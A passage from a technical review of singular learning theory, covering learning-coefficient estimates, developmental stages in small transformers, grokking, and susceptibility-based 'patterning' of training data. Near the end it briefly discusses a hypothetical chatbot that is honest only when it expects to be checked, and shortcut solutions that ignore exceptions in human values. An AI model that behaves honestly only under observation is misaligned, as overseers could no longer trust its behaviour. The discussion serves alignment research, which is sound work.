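The count of directions never settled either. Between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, each tenfold increase in τ multiplied the count by about four, and further increases multiplied it by more. This would happen if curvatures ranged from large to extremely small without a gap, so that raising τ always added more directions. Vaintrob made a similar objection about the singular values of trained networks, which also fall off without a natural cutoff. An estimate for a component of this model is therefore meaningful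 only together with the τ and r used to produce it.

The estimate also depends on the units used to measure the weights, although λ itself does not. When Ji and colleagues perturbed all weights by the same absolute amount rather than in proportion to their typical size, the correlation with causal effects at the final checkpoint rose from 0.64 to 0.86. This changed both the size of the perturbations and their relative weighting, so it is unclear which mattered more.

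The weakly localised SGLD estimates, which use draws from further away from the checkpoint, contained information that the curvatures missed. They tracked how well a linear readout could recover the distance to the last open bracket from the model's internal activity (partial correlation 0.46), which no measurement near the checkpoint did. But they did not track how this ability changed from one checkpoint to the next (correlation 0.02). The estimates were also related to how the loss departs from a quadratic, which was mostly another trend shared by the whole model.

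Interactions between components are a better reason to look beyond Fisher information. Suppose a model computes a + b − ab with both weights equal to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v², the same form as in the tiny network. Changing either weight alone has no effect, so each has an LLC of 0, but together they have an LLC of 1/2. This difference can't be detected from their Fisher matrix.

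Pythia-1B contains redundancy of a similar kind. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the individual removals suggest. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of the individual effects, but at only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight. For pairs of components, a measure of how one alters the network's response to the other correlated with the part of their joint effect that Fisher information could not explain. The correlation was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for comparable pairs elsewhere. The association is weak, but it appeared on three independent sets of strings.

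All of these findings come from one model, and most come from one artificial task. Most of the measurements varied one component while holding the others fixed, so they could miss singularities that involve many components. The near-perfect agreement with Fisher information might not hold for an LLC estimate of the whole model.

On ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation between LLC estimates and causal effects fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for such text. They prove that λ stays the same if a new distribution changes the probability of every input by no more than some fixed factor. Estimates at a finite τ can still change, and inputs that never occurred under the old distribution can add constraints that λ did not include.

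Rare inputs hardly affect the estimate even when they occur. Suppose a direction in the weights matters only for replies to a trigger found in one input in a million. Its curvature, averaged over all inputs, is a millionth of what it would be if every input contained the trigger. A direction that would have s = 9 with the trigger in every input instead has s = 0.000009 and adds about 0.0000045 to the estimate. In the limit that defines λ, the same direction would add the full 1/2.

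## Stages in the training of small transformers

Watanabe's free-energy formula describes how a posterior over weights can move from a simple solution to a more accurate one as the dataset grows. SGD instead changes a single setting of the weights in many small steps, a process the theorems do not cover. Researchers have therefore tested whether the loss and the learning coefficient also predict how SGD training proceeds, mostly in networks small enough to examine in detail.

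### Two kinds of transition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compares Bayesian learning and SGD in the same tiny network. The network is trained to compress six numbers, only one of which is nonzero, into two and then reconstruct the original six. It represents each input by an arrow in the plane. The six arrows can form a regular hexagon, or five can form a pentagon with the sixth unused. The gradient of the loss is zero at both arrangements, so training can linger there.

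The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. In the pentagon, the two coordinates of the unused arrow and one further parameter can vary without affecting the loss. The hexagon fixes all three, and each fixed parameter adds 1/2 to λ. According to the free-energy formula, the posterior should favour the pentagon when data are scarce and switch to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples.

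This is a Bayesian transition, in which more data change which region the posterior favours. In a dynamical transition, a training run stays near one arrangement for a while and then moves to another. With 1,000 examples, SGD lingered at arrangements from the same family, and the estimated LLC generally rose when the loss fell, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior prefers the hexagon at that sample size. They point out that two regions may be far apart or separated by weights with a high loss.

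A Bayesian transition therefore doesn't guarantee a dynamical one. Chen and colleagues propose the converse, that if SGD moves from one region to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their analysis supported it for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. They started many of the runs near a high-loss arrangement to make transitions easier to observe. Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't determine when SGD will move.

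### What a small language model learns first

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The first had two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters, and learned to predict ordinary text. The second had about 50,000 parameters and solved regression problems. Each input was a sequence of pairs (x, y), where y was a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise. The weights changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to work them out from the earlier pairs, which is called in-context learning.

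The researchers estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and fitted a smooth curve to the estimates. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve was almost flat, because a plateau suggests that the weights are staying near one solution. These boundaries divided each run into five stages. They then looked for changes in what the models computed.

| Training steps | What the language model learned | Evidence |
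|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict each token from the one before | Its predictions came closest to the corpus's two-token frequencies near the end of this stage |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Its loss on these fell relative to other text, and removing information about position began to harm it |
| 6,500–8,500 | The first part of an induction circuit | Two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token |
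| 8,500–17,000 | The rest of the induction circuit | Two second-layer heads began to find earlier matches, and predictions late in a passage improved relative to early ones |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found | – |

An induction circuit continues patterns that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a passage contains "Maria Lindqvist" and later "Maria" again, and each name is one token. A head in the first layer adds to "Lindqvist" the information that "Maria" came before it. When the second "Maria" appears, a head in the second layer uses that information to attend to "Lindqvist" and raises the probability that "Lindqvist" comes next.

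In its first 1,000 steps, the regression model learned to answer zero every time, which is the best prediction that doesn't use the earlier pairs. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs, but its average loss kept falling because it continued to improve on typical sequences.

The LLC also fell at times, in the language model's third stage and in the regression model while performance on large inputs was getting worse. Many weights in the regression model's final normalisation layer went to zero during that time. This made the model's output insensitive to many other weights, which may explain part of the fall. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why the LLC fell in the language model. The usual Bayesian transition trades a higher λ for a lower loss, so it doesn't describe these stages. A lower λ at the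 same loss would also reduce the free energy, but they regard a full explanation of the falls as an open problem.

Across five runs with different random seeds, the language model always went through the first four stages and the regression model through all five. The exact boundaries between stages depend on the spacing of checkpoints and the amount of smoothing. A more basic problem is that the LLC requires a local minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has usually not reached. The estimates were still stable with strong enough localisation, but nobody has a theoretical explanation for this.

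Measures of curvature alone revealed only one of the four boundaries in the regression model. This suggests that the LLC estimates here contained information beyond curvature, unlike most of the estimates for Pythia-1B's components. The experiment shows that changes in the LLC and in computation often coincide, but not that one causes the other.

### A general solution that disappears

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a case where training replaces a general solution with a specialised one. They used a similar regression problem, but drew the hidden weights of each sequence from a fixed list of M possibilities, called tasks. Their main model had 2.65 million parameters.

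A network can solve this problem in two ways. Ridge regression estimates the hidden weights from the pairs in each sequence, so it also works for tasks that are not on the list. The specialised solution memorises the list and averages the M tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs better. For any finite M, the specialised solution has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution, but it does worse than ridge regression on new tasks.

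With very few tasks, the networks went almost directly to the specialised solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they specialised. With 362 or more, they learned ridge regression and kept it. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended up in between. In the 16 to 128 range, a developer who tested a network on new tasks halfway through training would have found an ability that later training removed, even though the change lowered the training loss.

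Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade between loss and complexity. If the specialised solution has a loss lower by Δℓ and a learning coefficient higher by Δλ, the posterior switches to it at about the sample size n for which

n / ln n = Δλ / Δℓ.

In the company's filter example, Δλ was 5 and Δℓ was 0.01 nats, so the switch came at about 4,170 replies. With a Δℓ of 0.001 nats, it would come at about 54,500. With more tasks, the specialised solution has more to memorise, so Δλ should grow, and ridge regression comes closer to the best possible loss, so Δℓ shrinks. Both changes delay the switch. With very few tasks, the specialised solution should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so there is no reason to learn ridge regression first.

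The measurements partly support this account. The estimated LLC of the specialised networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression around the point where the temporary solution started to appear. But it stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, possibly because the networks only approximated the specialised solution. Carroll and colleagues measured networks at the end of training, so their value for ridge regression comes from networks that kept that solution, not from the temporary phase.

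The account fails for large M. For any finite list of tasks, the posterior must eventually shift away from ridge regression, but networks trained with M above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether these networks needed more training, lacked capacity, had lost the ability to change, or followed a rule other than Bayesian selection.

### Grokking and the time it takes

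In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Long after its training loss has become low, it suddenly starts to generalise. Researchers often study this with modular addition.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats which solution the posterior prefers and when SGD reaches it as separate questions. It derives λ for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. For addition modulo a prime p, each unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. One of these 3p weights is redundant, because larger input weights can compensate for smaller output weights. Under some general conditions, each distinct unit that a solution uses therefore adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, up to a maximum. For p = 53, that is 79 per unit, so a solution that uses fewer distinct units has a much lower λ. The paper also reports that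 LLC estimates made from training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation.

If the memorising and generalising solutions fit the training data equally well, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower λ once n is large enough for the free-energy formula to apply. If the generalising solution has the lower λ, the long delay before generalisation must come from how SGD moves through weight space, which the formula does not describe.

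*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether the free energy could predict the delay between memorising and generalising anyway. The idea comes from the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its activation energy. By analogy, the logarithm of the delay should depend linearly on the difference in free energy between the two states.

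Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40 per cent of the possible additions modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The fitted line had a negative slope but a low R², so differences in free energy explained little of the variation in time to grok. Lakkapragada counts the slope as support, although the formula in the paper implies a positive slope for any positive temperature. In a second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive. The analogy with the Arrhenius equation is also incomplete, because the energy in that equation is the height of the barrier between two states. Lakkapragada measured only the states and proposes estimating the barriers next.

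The LLC estimates used in these free energies may also have been too low. Lakkapragada's estimates for polynomials were below the expected λ, which should be about half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different coefficients equivalent, but a polynomial's values on any interval determine its coefficients, so the restriction leaves λ unchanged. More likely, some directions were too shallow to contribute their full 1/2 at the sampler's settings.

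### When the learner produces its own data

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves a version of the free-energy formula for reinforcement learning, where the data change with the policy. Each data point is a trajectory τ, the record of one episode, and the regret g(τ) takes the place of the loss. It measures how far the trajectory's reward falls below what the best policy would achieve on average from the same starting point. Because different policies w₁, …, wₙ produced the trajectories, the estimated regret of another policy w has to reweight them:

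Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ (q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)) · g(τᵢ),

where q_w(τ) is the probability of τ under policy w. The free energy near a best policy is again nGₙ + λ ln n, plus smaller terms.

The theorem requires that no possible trajectory has negative regret. This requirement holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail if an agent can get lucky. The theorem also drops the assumption that trajectories are identically distributed, but it still treats the sequence of policies as given and the trajectories as independent. In ordinary training, each policy depends on earlier trajectories.

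The accompanying experiment trained a network to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in others it could be anywhere. At first, the mouse moved up or left at random. It then learned to head reliably for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose, as the theory suggests. During the final stage, however, the LLC drifted down in every run while the policy hardly changed.

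An evaluation that always put the cheese in the corner could not distinguish the second stage from the third, because the mouse would reach the cheese in both. The LLC differed between the two stages, but a developer would still have to find out what the difference meant.

### A staircase without a posterior

Some results suggest that SGD resembles Bayesian learning. With a constant step size, its noise can make it sample approximately from a posterior. Levine also cites a derivation of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. However, staircases can also arise in training that involves no posterior.

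The clearest example is a deep linear network that starts with small weights. Its training breaks up into separate modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. If a mode has true strength s, the strength a that a two-layer network has learned so far follows

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is now a time constant. Starting from a₀, the network has learned half of the mode at time

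t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, modes of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 reach this point at about 1.9, 3.5 and 6.2. The loss therefore falls in steps while the network's complexity rises in steps. The calculation involves neither λ nor the number of examples, so this pattern is only weak evidence that training follows Bayesian selection.

Levine's open problem "Opposing staircases" is to connect the two theories in this model. Each plateau lies near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. The LLC is undefined there, because some nearby weights always have a lower loss and their volume doesn't shrink to zero. As one possible replacement, Levine suggests the exponent of the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. The problem is to find the right quantity, compute it for deep linear networks, and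 prove or refute that it rises as the loss falls.

In the smallest case, the suggested exponent falls between a saddle and a solution, when it should rise. Suppose a network multiplies its input by ab, and its loss is ½(s − ab)². Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from the saddle's by about s|ab|, so the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's is proportional to ε ln(1/ε), and the exponent is 1. At a solution, where ab = s, the weights with loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and the exponent is 1/2.

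Larger networks have a similar problem. The weights with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface between weights with lower loss and weights with higher loss, and the volume around such a surface shrinks no faster than ε. The exponent is therefore at most 1 at every saddle, however many modes the network has learned. Any quantity that rises in steps as the network learns more modes would need a different definition.

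### Warning before a stage begins

Developers could prevent a harmful change during training only if they knew about it beforehand. Hoogland and colleagues identified their stages from completed runs, and a plateau is recognisable only once the LLC has started to change again. Estimating the LLC at all checkpoints of their 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on a GPU. They then had to work out what had changed, using tests that relied partly on earlier research into induction circuits. They also expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus.

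One of their findings suggests that there may be earlier signs. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began passing information to each other during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

In principle, developers could forecast a transition by putting the loss and λ of the current and next solutions into the free-energy formula. But they would need to know the next solution before training found it. Carroll and colleagues could compare two solutions because they had formulas for both and had trained networks that ended at each. Developers would have neither the formulas nor the trained networks for a new kind of behaviour in a large model. They would also need a way to convert a sample size into a number of training steps and to account for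 the formula's smaller terms.

A real test of advance warning would use only checkpoints from before a transition to forecast when it will happen and which behaviour will change. Researchers would need to make these forecasts for new runs and count both missed transitions and false alarms. Lakkapragada's experiment comes closest to predicting the timing, but it used LLC estimates from both before and after each network grokked.

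## Choosing training data to decide which solution a network learns

Developers who cannot predict how a network will change might still be able to influence the result by choosing its training data. *You Are What You Eat* argues that most alignment methods are already attempts to do this, made without much understanding of how it works. The argument has four premises.

1. Networks that fit the training data equally well can behave differently on other inputs.
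2. They do so because they use different internal algorithms.
3. Patterns in the training data determine which algorithms a network acquires.
4. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data, so they affect those algorithms only indirectly.

If this argument is right, tests of behaviour are not enough. The first premise is the safest, since even two linear filters can agree on all the company's replies and disagree elsewhere. The third is only partly true because architecture matters too, and Skalse expects it to matter a lot. In the fourth, "data" is meant broadly. It covers fine-tuning on good answers and constitutional AI, in which a model revises its replies according to written principles. It also covers RLHF, where the model's own replies serve as data.

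The paper adds that training can go wrong even when the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss. Human values involve many exceptions, so a shortcut that ignores the exceptions may have a lower λ, and training may favour it at first, as with the simple solution in the company's filter example. But nobody has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned language model.

One objection is that alignment may not need such a theory, since machine learning has advanced without it. The paper replies that people first built steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme pressures. This comparison is a reason to want a theory, but it isn't evidence that singular learning theory is the right one.

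### How a model responds to a change in the data

In 2025 Garrett Baker and colleagues proposed measuring the link between data and structure with susceptibilities. Suppose we replace a small share h of the training distribution with examples of one kind, whose average loss is L′. The new loss is

L_h = (1 − h)L + hL′.

As in LLC estimation, we draw weights near the trained ones with a density proportional to exp(−τL_h), apart from the localisation term. Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the rise in loss when one attention head varies. Its susceptibility is

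χ = (1/τ) · d/dh E_h[φ], evaluated at h = 0.

Raising h multiplies the density at w by exp(−τh(L′(w) − L(w))), up to rescaling, so weights that do relatively well on the added examples become more likely. Differentiating the average of φ, including the rescaling, gives

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L).

Because the covariance is computed over draws from the original posterior, researchers can use one set of draws to estimate the response to thousands of possible changes without retraining the model.

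For example, suppose the company's filter has two components with one weight each. Half of its training replies test component A, which judges hostile wording, and half test component B, which judges technical detail. If u and v are the distances of the two weights from their trained values, let the excess loss be u² on the first kind of reply and v² on the second. The average is

L = (u² + v²)/2.

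With τ = 100 and no localisation, u and v are independent and each has variance 0.01. The components' contributions to the loss, u²/2 and v²/2, both average 0.005.

Suppose we add hostile replies, so that L′ − L = (u² − v²)/2. The variance of u²/2 is 0.00005, so the susceptibility is −0.00005 for A's contribution and +0.00005 for B's. With h = 0.1, the share of hostile replies in the data rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The predicted change, τχh, is −0.0005 for A and +0.0005 for B, which gives 0.0045 and 0.0055. The exact values are 0.00455 and 0.00556. The extra replies constrain A's weight more tightly and B's less tightly.

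A susceptibility is a derivative, so it is reliable only for small changes in the data. If the company used only hostile replies, the formula would predict a contribution of 0.01 for B, but the actual contribution would be infinite because nothing would constrain B's weight.

### Patterns in a small language model

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured these responses in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. It recorded how each attention head would respond to more training on each of 780,000 tokens in context. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should produce similar responses.

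A clustering algorithm found 510 groups. It separated asterisks used for multiplication from asterisks used for formatting, and grouped "will", "must", "should" and "would" together when they followed a subject. About half the groups (259) matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a larger Pythia model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into parts that people can often interpret. Some groups contain only one token in similar contexts, though, so some matches may show little more than that both methods pick out that token.

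The groups also stayed together when Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they clustered tokens directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 groups, possibly because sampling is harder in those models. Most of the patterns concern grammar, punctuation, code or mathematical notation. They are very different from a pattern such as "helps the user only when someone is checking".

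### Working backwards to the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turn the calculation around. Put the quantities to be controlled in a list μ, the possible changes in the data in a list h, and all the susceptibilities in a matrix χ. For small changes, and leaving out the factor τ,

dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ† dμ.

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired dμ. If no change produces dμ exactly, χ† gives the one that comes closest.

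Suppose the company wants to lower A's contribution by 0.0005 and raise B's by the same amount. Under the formula, it should raise the share of hostile replies by 0.05 and lower the share of technical ones by 0.05, which gives the same 55–45 mixture as before. To first order, no mixture can lower both contributions, because adding one kind of reply means removing some of the other.

Their first experiment used the 3-million-parameter language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had studied developmental stages. Earlier work had found that one direction in its susceptibility matrix connects repeated sequences in the text with the induction circuit, which continues such sequences. The formula therefore implies that giving the tokens in that direction more weight in the training loss should strengthen the circuit, and giving them less weight should suppress it.

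The researchers trained four models at each of four weightings. When the most strongly associated tokens had a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and were stronger. Models trained with the ordinary weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of four often had three.

This is good evidence that susceptibilities identified the right tokens. But the researchers compared the weighted models only with unweighted ones. A simple rule that selects repeated sequences might have worked as well, and would have needed much less compute. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. The intervention also changed how the model responded to some other patterns, and every altered weighting gave a higher loss on the original data than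 ordinary training.

### Two rules for matching brackets

The second experiment is closer to the alignment problem, because training could produce either of two rules that fit all the training data. Li and colleagues designed the task in 2025. The network has to decide whether a string of round brackets is correctly nested. The training set contains 200,000 strings, half of them correctly nested. It leaves out strings such as ) ) ( (, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order.

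A network can therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by counting the two kinds of bracket. Its score on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned. A network that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

Since both rules can fit perfectly, raising one rule's λ by 1 divides its posterior odds by about n, which is 200,000 here. Wang and Murfet wanted to find training strings that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 trained networks. They compared the three networks that scored highest on the omitted strings with the three that scored lowest.

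Two kinds of incorrect string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as ( ) ) ), would be correct without their last two brackets. "Almost equal" strings, such as ) ) ( ), have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and tend to have more closing than opening brackets partway through when read from left to right. The researchers generated thousands of each kind, replaced other incorrect strings with them, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

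| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Mean score on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Fell for both, but more for nesting | 0.497 |

Both rules reject all the added strings, so the labels gave no information about which rule the researchers wanted. Yet with more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This result, the clearest in the paper, shows that a dataset can strongly influence how networks generalise even when the candidate rules agree on every example.

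The evidence that the theory explains the result is weaker. The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but they lowered the LLCs of both rules. The shift towards nesting came from the larger fall in the nesting rule's LLC. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the training data may have been too large for the linear formula. They removed 67,100 of the 100,000 original incorrect strings and added four copies each of 19,000 new ones.

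The formula may also have a problem, because a susceptibility keeps φ fixed while the data change, but the LLC on the new data uses the new loss. In the two-component filter, λ is 1 for every mixture that contains both kinds of reply, even though the susceptibilities are not zero. The LLC measured afterwards is therefore better evidence than the derivation, though it may mostly reflect curvature. A direction needs a curvature of about 5 to contribute even half of its full amount at the bracket experiment's settings, according to the formula Ji and colleagues used for Pythia-1B.

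The researchers also made several choices by hand. They used the difference between the two rules' susceptibilities to approximate the pseudoinverse, looked for a recognisable type of string among the extreme examples, and wrote a rule to generate more. They did not report a control experiment in which they replaced the same number of strings with others chosen without susceptibilities. Such a control would separate the effect of the selection method from the effect of changing over a third of the incorrect examples.

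### Other predictions tested by retraining

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested whether susceptibilities can identify useful training data in a different setting. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. To make the training data, they chose a probability between 0.35 and 0.6 for each grid, filled each square with that probability, and discarded grids without a path.

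The researchers looked at squares that had to be occupied for a path to remain possible, given the squares the model had already seen. The susceptibilities for these squares suggested that the model would learn more about paths from grids with lower probabilities. Retrained models learned to complete paths faster when given more low-probability grids and more slowly when given more high-probability grids.

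Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient gave this ranking. Comparing the gradients on each type of grid with those on the required squares ranked the grids consistently, but the result changed sign twice while the model was learning about paths. However, this comparison takes much less computation than susceptibilities do, so susceptibilities have a limited advantage here.

In a second system, a transformer predicted the motion of 64 particles in a box. Hitchcock and colleagues measured how its attention heads would respond to data with stronger collisions. This response, called the susceptibility, changed from positive to negative as the model's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole model did not clearly change sign, so the researchers had to know which components to examine. They did not systematically study how the results depend on the sampler's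 settings.

If φ is the loss on one particular example, the same covariance estimates how training on another example affects it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed this into a way of tracing behaviour to individual training examples. Classical influence functions use the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which does not exist at a singular solution. The Bayesian version needs only the covariance

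−Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ),

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples. In regular models, its leading term is the classical formula.

To test the Bayesian method, Kreer and colleagues retrained image classifiers on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the resulting losses with each method's predictions. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical method, and better than two other methods. It did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models. On the largest Pythia models tested, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but retraining those models would have taken too much compute, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

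### What would have to be true for alignment

Wang and Murfet suggest using patterning to make undesirable solutions more complex. In the mouse-and-cheese experiment, for example, developers might look for training episodes that raise the λ of "go to the corner" relative to "go to the cheese". They also propose constraints on internal structure, such as "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". They call all these uses prospective.

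To apply the method, developers must be able to recognise the solution they want. In the bracket experiment, the researchers had networks that had learned each rule and used the omitted strings to tell them apart. But anyone who has those strings could label some of them as incorrect and add them to the training set, which would rule out counting directly. Patterning would be most valuable when developers cannot write or label such examples, but then they would also struggle to obtain and identify models that have learned each solution.

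Suppose the company wants a chatbot that is honest even when it doesn't expect anyone to check. The company could deliberately train a chatbot that is honest only when it expects a check, then measure its susceptibilities, but one that arose by accident might work differently. The constraint on deception has a separate problem, because a scam filter has to respond to deception to detect it.

Even when we know which solution we want, choosing the training data may not make networks learn it reliably enough. The almost-equal strings raised the mean score for the wanted nesting rule only to 0.497. Eliminating that rule was much easier than making networks learn it consistently. Later training could also undo the choice. *You Are What You Eat* notes that further fine-tuning can easily remove the effects of current safety training.

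The method also assumes that changes in the local posterior predict changes in SGD training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that susceptibilities describe an average over weights near the current ones, not what a network does when training continues. The retraining experiments support the assumption in a few small systems. In reinforcement learning, where the data change with the model, a correction computed at the start may soon become outdated.

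Wang and Murfet hope to adjust the data repeatedly during training, and to save compute by training a second model to predict susceptibilities. They expect measurement to take less compute relative to training in larger models, because training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components grows in proportion to size. So far, the largest model they have retrained has 3 million parameters, and they have controlled only how models continue repeated text and classify brackets. No published experiment has used patterning to change the values of a frontier model.
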